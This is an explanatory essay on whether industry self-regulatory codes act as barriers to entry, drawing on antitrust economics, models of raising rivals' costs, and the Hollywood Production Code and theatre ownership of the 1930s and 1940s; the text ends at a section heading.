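# Industry self-regulatory codes as barriers to entry

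## The argument that industry codes protect established firms

In industry self-regulation, the firms in a trade write and enforce rules for their own conduct without a statute requiring it. Film studios, doctors, advertisers and electrical manufacturers have all done this. The written rules are called a self-regulatory code. Many such codes follow a legislative threat, which is a credible prospect that government will regulate if the industry does not act.

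Critics argue that industry codes protect incumbents, the firms already established in the market when the industry adopts a code. Incumbents write the code knowing which rules they can meet cheaply and which would hurt a newcomer, and nobody represents firms that do not exist yet. Products usually reach buyers through outlets such as theatres or magazine wholesalers. If the incumbents own these outlets or can put pressure on them, they can shut out anyone who will not comply. The public then gets fewer products at higher prices, and a legislature that might have written fairer rules drops the subject because the industry seems to have dealt with it.

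A dispute over electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings, is a nearly pure example of established firms using a code to keep out a competitor. It reached the US Supreme Court in 1988. *Self Regulation and Antitrust* (Pitofsky, 1998), a speech by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, describes the case. An association published a voluntary code for electrical equipment, which local governments had copied into their safety rules. The code required steel conduit in high-rise buildings. A new firm offered plastic conduit, which it claimed was cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. The steel interests sent 230 people to the association's annual meeting to vote against plastic, and the proposal to allow it failed by 394 votes to 390. Few disputes over codes leave such clear evidence. This code also got much of its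 force from local law, whereas film studios, comics publishers and broadcasters had to enforce their codes by other means.

### Three codes written under threat

The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, the trade association of the big Hollywood studios, adopted its Production Code in 1930. In 1934, with Catholic bishops organising a boycott, it set up an office to enforce the code, and member companies agreed not to release a film without the office's seal of approval. Several states and many cities already ran censorship boards, and the studios feared more of them and a federal censor.

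Comics publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America in 1954 and adopted the Comics Code that October. A US Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency had held hearings on crime and horror comics a few months earlier, and states and cities were writing their own restrictions.

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) adopted a radio code in 1929, two years after Congress set up a commission to license stations. Its television code took effect in 1952. Stations could lose their federal licences, so they feared federal control of programmes and advertising. A proposal before the Senate in 1951 would have created a citizens' board to review what they aired.

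### What counts as a barrier to entry

Economists have argued since the 1950s over what counts as a barrier to entry. The OECD's *Barriers to Entry* (2006), a collection of papers from a meeting of competition authorities, reviews seven definitions and endorses none. Two of them dominate the antitrust literature, according to the economist Richard Schmalensee (2004, in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*). Joe Bain wrote in 1956 that a barrier exists to the extent that established firms can, in the long run, keep prices above the lowest average cost without attracting new firms. In 1968, George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost of production that a firm trying to enter must bear and firms already in the industry do not.

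Stigler's and Bain's definitions can give different answers when every firm pays the same cost, as most codes appear to require on paper. For example, if a code requires every producer to maintain a review office at a fixed yearly cost, newcomers and incumbents pay the same, so there is no barrier on Stigler's definition. There may well be one on Bain's, because a small producer has to recover that cost from far fewer sales, and the market may not have room for another firm that has to recover it.

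Schmalensee makes the point with a small model. Demand is 1 minus the price, production costs nothing, and each firm must pay a one-off, unrecoverable (sunk) cost to enter. One merged incumbent holds the market. Each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given, so with N entrants the price is 1/(N+2) and each firm earns 1/(N+2)² before its entry cost. N entrants can therefore survive only if entry costs less than 1/(N+2)².

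If entry costs 0.12, a lone entrant would earn 1/9, about 0.11, so it stays out and the monopolist keeps charging 0.50. That holds even if the incumbent also paid 0.12, in which case Stigler would see no barrier. If entry instead costs 0.05 and the incumbent paid only 0.01, Stigler would see a barrier, yet two firms enter and the price halves to 0.25. What the incumbent spent doesn't affect whether other firms enter. Schmalensee concludes that Bain's definition suits antitrust better, and he cites a leading treatise as saying that antitrust analysis has mostly used it.

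Bain's definition also has a gap, which the economist Harold Demsetz showed with an example about taxis. A city requires every taxi to carry a medallion, issues fewer medallions than there would otherwise be taxis, and sells them at the market price. Stigler would find no barrier because all owners pay the same price, and Bain would find none because the price of the medallion absorbs the extra profit, yet the city still has too few taxis. A code that caps an industry's total sales could hurt buyers in the same way without giving any firm an advantage over another, and that harm needs separate treatment.

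A looser definition of a barrier to entry works for most codes. It is a cost or obstacle that affects new or smaller firms more than established ones. A fee that is the same for every firm counts if it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A barrier can also be temporary. The OECD papers put most weight on whether entry will come soon enough and on a large enough scale to matter, and many competition agencies treat two years as the longest acceptable delay. Not all barriers are bad. Safety rules make it harder to start a business hauling nuclear waste, but few people would want to remove them.

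### From captured agencies to private codes

Suspicion of industry codes draws heavily on a theory of government regulation. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), Stigler treated regulation as something firms obtain in a political market, much as they obtain other goods. The state can hand out money, prohibit and compel. An industry that wants this power used in its favor can offer lobbying, campaign finance and jobs for politicians who leave office. In their assessment of the article, the regulation scholars Carrigan and Coglianese write that one of the things the industry can get in return is a barrier against potential competitors.

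Consumers lose this contest because a compact group of producers can organise far more easily than a large, scattered and poorly informed public. An essay in ProMarket (2021), published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson. Stigler concluded that an industry usually obtains the regulation it lives under, and that this regulation works mainly to its advantage. Economists came to call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

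That conclusion, the most famous line in the article, is also the theory's weak point. A sympathetic essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary cites it first in support of the charge that Stigler "overclaims". *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, summarises a milder version later offered by Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's work. In this version, a rule can do real good for health or safety and still favour large firms. Peltzman's examples are the US requirement that drug makers prove new drugs safe and effective, whose cost big companies bear more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, after which many small banks closed or sold up. The banking example is weaker, since small American banks had been disappearing through mergers for decades before 2010. Peltzman's general point still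 holds, and it fits industry codes better than Stigler's original conclusion because it allows for a code that protects both children and established firms.

With a private code, an industry does not have to win over officials who must also listen to others, as it would to capture a regulatory agency. In a survey of the literature, the legal scholar Anthony Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's line that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset" (Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*).

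The argument is weaker when applied to trade associations, because they lack an agency's legal power unless the state gives them some. Ogus finds the danger mainly where the state does so, by giving a professional body legal control over who may practise. Most of the evidence he surveys comes from trades of that kind. Researchers found strong signs that restricted entry raised earnings for eyeglass suppliers, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists, and weaker signs for architects and some other medical professions. A general study found a significant link between licensing and earnings in about half the trades it covered. These results are hard to interpret, because high earnings may simply repay long training. They also apply only partly to film or comics. A publisher with no licence to lose can ignore a trade association, unless the association controls something the publisher needs.

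Ogus also reports objections to the theory. Barry Weingast, a political scientist, noticed that many of the restrictions professions impose on themselves reduce their profits, and he interpreted them as attempts to reassure customers who cannot judge quality. Robert Dingwall and Paul Fenn doubted that self-interest alone could keep entry restrictions stable for so long, since pressure from would-be entrants should eventually break them down. Unregulated substitutes often do appear. The film, comics and broadcasting codes all contain rules that cost their own industries money, and these are harder to explain if the purpose of the codes was profit.

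Studies of advertising and of commodity exchanges, again in Ogus's survey, found that self-regulators enforced their rules aggressively only once they saw a risk of public intervention. The threat of legislation can therefore make a code do what the firms that wrote it promised the public. It also gives those firms a respectable reason to make outsiders comply, and an observer will find it hard to tell which purpose the enforcement serves.

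### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this difficulty "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups with an interest in bans on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists argued publicly for the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, made money from the bans because their lawful competitors closed for the day, and they could benefit without coordinating with the Baptists.

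The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes much proposed AI regulation, uses the idea to explain why AI developers might welcome rules that safety advocates want for other reasons. It grants that many advocates are sincere and that such alliances need not be cynical, since people in the industry may share the advocates' worries. Whatever the motive, compliance costs can fall harder on smaller firms, and incumbents can gain by raising their rivals' costs.

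Motives are therefore weak evidence of a code's effects. The Catholic campaigners of 1934 were plainly sincere in what they preached about films, but their sincerity does not show whether the studios' seal kept independent producers off the screen. Likewise, an incumbent's profit from a rule does not prove that the rule is useless, or even that the incumbent sought it for profit. Internal letters and testimony about motive are still useful, mostly because they can show what the people who wrote a rule expected it to do.

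R Street concludes from this that private governance is preferable to public regulation, which many critics of industry codes would dispute. It argues that several private rule-makers would compete and so keep one another honest. Ogus discusses a similar remedy. There was little such competition in film, comics and broadcasting, where a single trade association ran the code that mattered.

### How antitrust law sorts good codes from bad

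A code is an agreement among competitors, and such agreements are suspect under antitrust law. US courts have two main tests for them. Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever their benefits. Under the rule of reason, the usual test for industry codes, an agreement is illegal only if its harm to competition outweighs its benefits. Charles Rule, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in a speech that his department reserved the per se rule for shams, meaning codes that disguise a cartel (Rule 1989, in *Business Self-Regulation*). It would object to a genuine code that merely excluded somebody only if three conditions held: there were signs that firms in the market were already using market power, the code controlled access to the market, and there was no legitimate reason for the exclusion, such as efficiency or an honest concern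 for safety. This was enforcement policy from an administration wary of antitrust, and the courts did not have to follow it. In 1982 a federal court had applied the per se rule to one of the broadcasters' advertising restrictions.

### What defenders of codes reply

Rule started from the premise that exclusion is often the whole purpose of a code, as when a standard is meant to keep unsafe products and incompetent practitioners off the market. The economic case for such standards is that when customers cannot judge quality before they buy, one bad seller damages the reputation of all. Sellers therefore have a common interest in policing quality, and customers do not have to check for themselves.

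Pitofsky gave the fullest statement of both sides. In favour of industry rules, he argued that they can be introduced sooner than laws and changed faster, draw on expertise that officials lack, and cover conduct that no law forbids. His favourite example was the American advertising industry's review system, which had handled over 3,500 complaints since 1971. Advertisers voluntarily changed or dropped the advertisement in a clear majority of cases. He also pointed to parental advisories for violent television programmes, which the Justice Department cleared in 1994 because they gave viewers information and seemed unlikely to reduce competition.

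Pitofsky contrasted these with the American Medical Association's old code of ethics, which barred doctors from various forms of advertising, from underbidding one another for contracts and from taking salaried posts with certain hospitals and health plans, all in the name of professional standards. The FTC held the restraints unlawful in 1979. To tell such cases apart, he looked at whether the restriction served the economic interest of the firms that wrote it. Where it did not, he thought competitive concern was less likely. That is a sensible first filter, although nearly every code serves the interest of the firms that wrote it in at least one way, since it may prevent legislation.

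Defenders count this as a benefit too. A censorship board or a badly drafted statute might have harmed small producers more than any trade association could, and a firm can at least try to sell without a seal, but it cannot lawfully ignore a statute. However, the law never passed, so nobody can compare its effects with those of the code. The argument's strength depends heavily on whether firms outside the code really could sell without approval. Rule also made this condition central, arguing that markets can correct a bad standard over time as long as nobody coercively bars firms from selling something different.

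### Five questions for every code

General arguments do not decide between these positions, so each code needs the same examination.

1. Does the code burden rivals more than incumbents? The cost per sale matters here, as does whether the banned material was something rivals sold and incumbents did not.
2. Can its authors enforce it on outsiders? Without a law, that usually takes control over outlets.
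3. Did incumbents gain? Higher profits or market share would suggest so, but the taxi medallions show that a restriction can bite without leaving high profits behind.
4. Did entry, or rivals' share of the market, fall after the industry adopted or began to enforce the code?
5. Does another cause explain the fall? Long periods without new firms can mean that a market is in decline and attracts nobody, as the OECD papers warn. For film and comics in the 1950s the obvious candidate is television.

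## How a code's costs can fall harder on rivals

A code can cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Both have to learn the rules, pay someone to check their products, keep records and deal with the association. These are largely fixed costs, meaning they do not change with the amount a firm sells.

Suppose complying with a code costs every firm $200,000 a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $200 million in sales and 10% for a firm with $2 million. If both earned a profit of 8% of revenue before the code, the large firm's profit falls from $16 million to $15.8 million, and the small firm's profit of $160,000 becomes a loss of $40,000.

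The small firm can't simply add the cost of the code to its price. If both firms charge $10 a unit and the code costs the large firm 1 cent a unit and the small firm $1, customers will not pay the small firm $11 for much the same thing they can buy for $10.01. A firm considering entering the market will work this out beforehand.

The effect depends heavily on the amounts. If the bill were $2,000, it would take 0.1% of the small firm's revenue and probably drive nobody out. An association can also scale its fees to the size of the firm, as the American film raters do, but it can't scale the hours a producer spends on the rules. The worry that safety testing could favour the largest AI developers rests on the same arithmetic.

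### Why a firm might want a cost it also has to pay

Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that an incumbent would often want higher compliance costs, even though it pays them too. In their model, one firm can raise every firm's fixed costs by the same amount, including its own, for example by lobbying for a burdensome rule. A firm that leaves the market no longer pays these costs. If the increase is just large enough to make one rival leave, the remaining firms face less competition, and their extra profit can exceed the extra cost.

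In the simple textbook market used earlier to compare definitions of a barrier, the price with n equal firms is 1/(n+1), and each firm earns 1/(n+1)² before fixed costs. Each firm would earn 0.04 if there were four firms and about 0.028 if there were five. If the fixed cost is 0.03, four firms can operate profitably but five cannot, and each of the four makes a profit of 0.01.

If one of them raises everyone's fixed cost to 0.04, four firms can no longer make a profit, so one leaves. The other three each earn 0.0625 before the fixed cost and 0.0225 after it, more than double their earlier profit, even though their fixed cost rose by a third. The price rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If the firm could choose any level of fixed cost, it would raise it until no rivals were left. That takes a fixed cost of about 0.111, which leaves the firm a profit of 0.139 at a price of 0.50.

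This works because firms in a market with free entry have little profit to lose, since firms enter until one more could not cover its costs. Removing a competitor also raises the remaining firms' profits more when there are few of them. Hviid and Olczak prove that the strategy is profitable whenever profit per firm is convex in the number of firms, meaning that each extra competitor reduces profit per firm by less than the one before. Most standard models of competition among a few firms have this property.

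The surviving firm may be the less efficient one. Suppose that buyers would pay at most $100 for a product and that each additional unit on the market lowers the price by $1. Firm A, which can raise fixed costs, spends $42 to make a unit, while its only rival, Firm B, spends $38. When they compete, A earns $324, B earns $484, and the price is $60. If A raises each firm's fixed cost to $484, B makes no profit and exits. A then earns $841 as a monopolist, keeps $357 after paying the fixed cost, and charges $71.

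This result may not apply directly to trade associations, because the model gives a single firm the power to raise costs, whereas a code needs the agreement of many members. Some of them may be so small that the higher costs would force them to leave the market, and they would presumably vote against the code. The argument is therefore stronger where a few large firms control the drafting. It also assumes that a firm can avoid the cost by leaving. A firm that has already spent some of the money and can't recover it may stay and take losses for a while, and the competitors may start to coordinate their prices instead. Hviid and Olczak cite a laboratory experiment in which sellers with large fixed costs did try to signal higher prices to one another.

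They advise officials to be alert when a firm argues for a rule that seems to be against its own narrow interest, since the rule may leave it with fewer competitors. This is sound advice, but such a firm may also be sincere.

### Raising rivals' costs without driving them out

An incumbent can profit from a code even if no rival leaves the market. The standard account is *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a paper issued by the Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau. It compares raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up and then tries to recover the loss through higher prices. Predatory pricing is expensive and uncertain, but a large firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain at once, because the rivals cut their output and the price rises. The firm doesn't need deeper reserves than its rivals, and its threat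 is more believable because it may be unable to reverse the change later. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

Their model has a fringe of small firms and one dominant firm, which sets the price and supplies the customers that the fringe does not. Each small firm sells until another unit would cost more to make than it brings in. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell its old quantity at a higher price. At that quantity, it gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does.

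In a hypothetical market, for example, one large firm competes with ten small ones. Buyers want 220 units minus 10 for every dollar of the price. Each small firm's costs start at $4 for its first unit and rise steadily, so it sells one unit for every dollar the price is above $4. The large firm can make any quantity at $5 a unit. Its most profitable price is $9, at which buyers want 130 units, the small firms supply 50 and the large firm supplies 80.

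The industry then adopts a code that adds $2 to a small firm's cost per unit and 50 cents to the large firm's. If the large firm still sells 80 units, the price settles at $10. The large firm gains because its price has risen by $1 and its cost per unit by only 50 cents. The last column changes only the code's cost to the large firm, which is now $1.50 a unit.

| | Before the code | Code costs the large firm $0.50 a unit | Code costs the large firm $1.50 a unit |
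|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $9.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Large firm's cost per unit | $5.00 | $5.50 | $6.50 |
| Large firm's profit on 80 units | $320 | $360 | $280 |
| Each small firm's sales | 5 units | 4 units | 4 units |
| Each small firm's profit | $12.50 | $8.00 | $8.00 |

In the last column, the code hurts the small firms as much as before, but the large firm also loses and so has no reason to want it. Even if it adjusted its output, it would still be worse off, with a profit of at most about $281.

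Only half of the small firms' extra $2 reached the price, because as the price rose, buyers bought less and the small firms won back some sales. Less of the cost reaches the price when buyers can more easily do without the product. If buyers cut their purchases by three times as much for each extra dollar, the same code would raise the price by 50 cents at the large firm's original output, and the large firm would gain nothing. An incumbent's gain in film or comics therefore depends partly on what else people could do with their time and money.

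An equal rise in unit costs, unlike an equal rise in fixed costs, usually leaves the incumbent worse off. Salop and Scheffman describe an exception for industries already protected against entry. If a rule raises the cost of an additional unit by more than it raises average cost, and buyers are not very sensitive to price, the price can rise by more than every firm's average cost does. The rule then works rather like a cartel because it gives every firm a reason to produce less. Small members could support such a code because they gain from it too.

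A code that raises rivals' costs does not necessarily harm them, because the price they receive also rises and their profits can in principle go up or down. Buyers generally lose when costs and prices rise, but they may come out ahead if the rule makes the product worth more to them. For example, parents who trust a seal might prefer a comic at 12 cents with the seal to one at 10 cents without it. An analysis of a code has to compare that gain in value with the rise in price.

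### Wages in the coal industry

In the 1960s a small coal company alleged in court that large mine operators had agreed with the miners' union on an industry-wide wage to drive small mines out of business. The economist Oliver Williamson analyzed this dispute, known as the Pennington case, in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968). He modelled how a common wage could act as a barrier and examined conditions in the soft-coal industry. Large mines had more machinery and needed fewer workers per ton, so the same wage raised their costs less than it raised those of small mines.

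In 1910, a miner with a pick and black powder could dig about three tons a day on average, and modern equipment later raised that to about fifteen. At those rates, if all mines pay the same daily wage with no exemptions, a $3 rise in that wage adds $1 to the cost of a ton dug by hand and 20 cents to the cost of a ton dug by machine. If the price of coal then rises by 50 cents a ton, the mechanised mine gains 30 cents a ton and the hand mine loses 50.

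An industry code that applies the same rule to every firm can work in the same way if firms differ in how they produce. A requirement to have every script or page reviewed costs more per sale for a firm that makes many titles with small audiences than for one that makes a few hits. However, the coal operators had a union to impose the wage on other mines. Hviid and Olczak point out that a firm cannot hurt rivals by overpaying its workers if the rivals can hire others for less, and they leave open how much the strategy matters in practice.

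Trade associations usually have weaker means of enforcing their rules than unions do. Lopatka (1991), in *Antitrust and Professional Rules*, lists several ways in which professional rules can harm competition, including raising the production costs of marginal suppliers and the fixed costs of newcomers. But he doubts that national associations of manufacturers can generally do the same. In his account, governments have typically not adopted these associations' rules, and membership is not commercially valuable enough to keep a firm that could make more money by breaking them, so such a firm would probably leave. Associations also can't use the threat of expulsion against firms that never joined.

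### Models of industries that write their own rules

The models discussed so far show how a costly rule affects competitors but explain little about which rules an industry would choose. Several economists have studied that choice, and their answers depend on what customers can see and who could intervene.

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) considers markets where customers cannot judge quality before they buy. They will pay only for average quality, so the better sellers earn too little and leave, and the average falls. A minimum standard can stop this, and is most likely to help when customers care a lot about quality, when their demand does not depend much on price, when better quality is cheap to provide and when few people are content with a poor version at a low price. If sellers set the standard themselves, it could be too low or too high. Leland thought it more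 likely to be too high, since strict standards reduce the number of competitors. The customers who lose are mostly those who would have bought the cheap version.

According to Ogus, Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1981) showed formally that the rules of a self-governing profession may create barriers to entry and so give established practitioners substantial rents, meaning earnings above what it would take to keep them in the trade. Ogus adds that practitioners may also value a quiet life, so some of these rents are not monetary and would be missed by tests of the theory that use profit figures. By contrast, he also cites work predicting that self-regulation will hold up when the industry can monitor its members cheaply, has few local markets and has customers who can easily switch sellers.

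Neither of these arguments depends on the possibility of legislation, but *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) includes it. In the paper's model, consumers can obtain regulation only by organising politically, which is costly, and firms can deter them from organising by acting voluntarily first.

Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them $6 million. With no code, they campaign and end up $4 million better off. If the industry instead adopts a code that gives them $4.1 million of that benefit, the law would add only $5.9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. Consumers don't campaign and end up slightly better off than if they had, and the industry avoids the rest of the law. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a code adopted to head off a law can leave both sides better off. An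 ordinary incumbent deters entry by making it less rewarding to compete, whereas these firms deter consumers from entering politics by treating them better.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea with data on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in conservation group membership as a sign of a rising threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases as membership grew. This supports the claim that fear of a law changes behaviour, although membership may also grow for reasons that affect pollution directly.

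The bargain depends on consumers judging the code correctly. If they believe that a code worth $1 million is worth $4.1 million, they drop the campaign and are $3 million worse off than if the industry had done nothing. There is some evidence that modest programmes have a large political effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This gives an industry a reason to press holdouts to sign even if it isn't trying to raise their costs, though the pressure may still raise them.

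The lobbying model also leaves out the small producer outside the association. Consumers and incumbents can both be content with an arrangement that puts such a firm out of business. Whether consumers lose when it closes depends on what it sold and whether another firm would make the same product.

An association can also weaken competition by enforcing its rules too loosely. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this with the American bodies that regulate stockbrokers in mind. In the model, brokers compete for customers and may cheat them. A self-regulatory body, acting in its members' interest, decides how often to investigate and how to punish fraud. It investigates less often than customers would like, and the paper concludes that control over enforcement gives market power to sellers who would otherwise compete. One explanation is that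 a broker who earns little from honest dealing has little to lose by cheating. If investigations are rare, customers cannot safely take the cheapest offer, so brokers don't have to undercut each other as much.

In this model, a threat of government enforcement improves matters only up to a point, because the body enforces just enough to keep the government out. Ogus surveyed studies in which commodity exchanges and advertisers behaved in roughly this way. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* describes a laboratory experiment in which the model's predictions also held up. Oversight can largely offset the market power even if the government is less efficient at it than the industry. The experiment tests whether people respond to the incentives as the theory predicts, under conditions chosen to fit the theory, so it does not show how often real associations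 face such incentives.

Even active investigation may not help customers. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) considers sellers who already lose business when customers suspect them of cheating. The threat of investigation by the industry can partly replace this loss as a punishment, which may leave sellers better off and customers worse off.

In Leland's model, the likely harm comes from a standard that is too strict and excludes cheaper sellers, whereas in the brokers' model it comes from enforcement that is too weak, which need not exclude anyone. Evidence that a code was lax therefore counts against the claim that it was a barrier to entry, but does not show that the code was harmless. A code can also be lax towards members and strict towards outsiders, if the association can enforce it on both.

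### Chemical plants and web vendors

The chemical industry is a good test of what a code does without penalties. After a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American trade association of chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit sanctions for breaking them.

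In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used federal records of toxic releases to follow several thousand American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, comparing them with plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulatory programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox interpret this as opportunism, in which weak penalties let poor performers benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing much to earn it.

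Their study measured pollution, not entry, prices or profits, so it can't show whether Responsible Care protected its members from competition. It does make that less likely, because a programme that let polluters in and left them alone can hardly have raised anyone's costs much. The comparison with non-members is also limited, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have expected trouble over their emissions anyway. The result doesn't contradict the finding that firms cut toxic releases when threatened with regulation, since a threatened law would cover members and non-members alike.

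The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, provides evidence of the opposite kind. It took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied its effect on companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. They recorded which of these vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect.

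In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% on an index that increases when a few firms hold more of the business. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and those owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

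A website that uses a careless vendor can itself be liable, so it has a reason to prefer vendors whose compliance it trusts. Small vendors can lose business this way even if they comply fully. The same could happen under an industry code if theatres or wholesalers feared public criticism and dealt only with well-known suppliers. This would be a barrier to entry even if the suppliers had not conspired.

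The GDPR figures do not provide an estimate of the effect of codes, or even an upper limit on it. A code might have a weaker effect because firms can opt out of many codes, whereas the law applied to everyone. However, Google and Facebook did not write the GDPR, while incumbents do write codes and could choose rules that burden rivals more than the GDPR did. The study's results also depend on when concentration is measured. It had risen markedly by the summer of 2018, but at the end of the year the rise was mostly in advertising.

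## Theatres closed to unapproved films

A film producer in the 1930s and 1940s could ignore the Production Code without breaking any law, but might then have trouble finding theatres. Whether the Code protected the big studios depends on how strictly they kept films without a seal out of their theatres, and on how much such a film could earn elsewhere.

### How a film got its seal

Hollywood's early rules had little force. In 1927 the studios' association circulated a list of subjects to avoid or handle with care, but in 1929 producers submitted only 21% of their scripts for review, according to *Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018). The association also enforced the Production Code loosely until the boycott campaign of 1934. It then put Joseph Breen, a prominent Catholic and former journalist, in charge of its new enforcement office, the Production Code Administration.

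The Film Year Book (1935) describes how Breen's staff checked a film at several stages. They compared the script with the Code and marked the danger points. Early in production they met the studio heads and directors to agree on how to treat doubtful scenes. They then watched the finished picture and, if it passed, issued a certificate of approval. The Margaret Herrick Library's *Motion Picture Association of America. Production Code Administration records*, a guide to the office's surviving files, adds that members had to submit every screenplay and display the seal on every film they released.

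In return, producers learned of likely censorship problems at the script stage, when changing a page cost far less than cutting a finished film. In August 1939 Breen wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, about a draft script for a remake of *The Front Page*. According to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, Breen found the script acceptable with a few exceptions and warned Cohn about something the British film censors would not pass. American states and cities also had censors, and distributors paid for their reviews.

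Breen's office rarely refused a film outright. By Piepenburg's count, it rejected about 40 of nearly 6,000 submissions between 1935 and 1945 and later approved 13 of those, which leaves about 27, or fewer than one in 200. The low rate could mean that the office was lenient, or that it was strict but producers knew the rules and did not spend money on scripts that had no chance. Some of the burden also fell on the big studios. Paramount got a seal for *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1943) only after cutting key scenes, and critics complained that the cuts had ruined it.

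Appeals were a more obvious problem for outsiders. A producer who disagreed with Breen could appeal only to the presidents of the association's member companies in New York, as a federal study, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), noted. Independent producers therefore had to appeal to their competitors, while the big studios had their own presidents on the panel.

### What the members promised

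The studios promised not to release unapproved films, and not to distribute or promote them, even indirectly. The federal judge Bright (1946) quoted the wording of this promise in *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*.

The association at first backed the Code with a $25,000 penalty. Piepenburg describes this as a penalty on member firms that violated the Code, so it did not apply to independent producers or theatre owners who had never joined. The association's lawyers later recommended removing it because they feared it broke antitrust laws. Piepenburg does not date their advice, but the promise Bright quoted in 1946 includes no sum of money.

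Accounts differ on whether the studios also promised not to show films without a seal. Piepenburg and *1934 June 13*, an entry in an online history of civil liberties, both say that the big theatre circuits had agreed to show only approved films. The promise in Bright's opinion covers only release and distribution. The rule on showing may have lapsed by then, or it may have rested on an understanding between companies that owned both studios and theatres.

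The difference matters because an independent producer could avoid a ban on distribution by using a distributor outside the association. United Artists, which distributed independent films, was not a member in 1946, and Bright counted at least three other distributors that were not members. In many cities, however, no distributor could avoid the theatres that were closed to unapproved films.

### Why a sixth of the theatres mattered

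The best figures on theatres come from *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the government's antitrust case against eight film companies. Five of the eight owned theatres: Paramount, Loew's (the owner of MGM), Twentieth Century Fox, Warner Brothers and RKO. The Court's figures for these five are for 1945. Film rental is the money a theatre pays a distributor to show a film, and a first-run theatre shows films when they first open in an area.

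| | Theatres in which the five majors had an interest | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All US theatres | 3,137 of 18,076 | 17% |
| First-run theatres, cities over 100,000 people | not given | at least 70% |
| First-run theatres, cities of 25,000 to 100,000 | 577 of 978 | about 60% |
| Domestic film rental paid to the eight companies | not applicable | 45% |

If 17% of the theatres paid 45% of the rental, they paid on average nearly four times as much each as the other theatres. Harrison's Reports (1946), a trade paper, printed a higher estimate of the concentration, in which the leading 1,000 theatres supplied at least 60 to 75% of each of the five majors' domestic rental. That estimate may be somewhat high, because it came from people arguing that the majors controlled exhibition.

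First-run theatres were large and charged the most, and other theatres had to wait to show the same film. According to Piepenburg, later-run theatres chose their films largely by first-run earnings. A film that missed the first-run theatres could therefore lose later bookings too. The Court found no independent first-run theatre in 38 of the 92 largest cities.

Suppose a film would earn $1 million in rental if every theatre would show it, and cost $700,000 to make and sell. If the majors' theatres refuse it and its earnings follow the pattern in the table, it earns $550,000 and loses $150,000, even though 83% of the country's theatres would still show it. The producer might recover some of the loss through longer runs in independent theatres, but could also lose more if later-run theatres followed the first-run theatres in refusing the film.

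In its opinion, printed in the Motion Picture Herald (1946), the trial court had thought it unlikely that the majors, which owned little more than a sixth of all theatres, had a monopoly that justified making them sell their theatres. Paramount, the largest owner, had only 7.72%. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that first-run business was the core of the case and that the trial court had made no finding on monopoly there.

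The practices that the Supreme Court condemned included fixing ticket prices, imposing long waits between runs, and block-booking, in which a distributor licensed one film only if the theatre also took others. The Production Code was not among them. Block-booking could hurt independent producers even without the Code, because a theatre that had to take a studio's whole output had fewer dates left for their films. Large circuits also won contract terms that small theatres did not get, including one that excluded foreign and independently produced pictures.

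The Court also wrote that "the public will be denied access to none" of the films, since those who missed the first run could see a later one. This passage is sometimes awkward for critics of the Code, but the Court was discussing films already on the market. Monopoly in production was no longer an issue in the case, so the Court had no reason to consider films that were never made.

### Howard Hughes and *The Outlaw*

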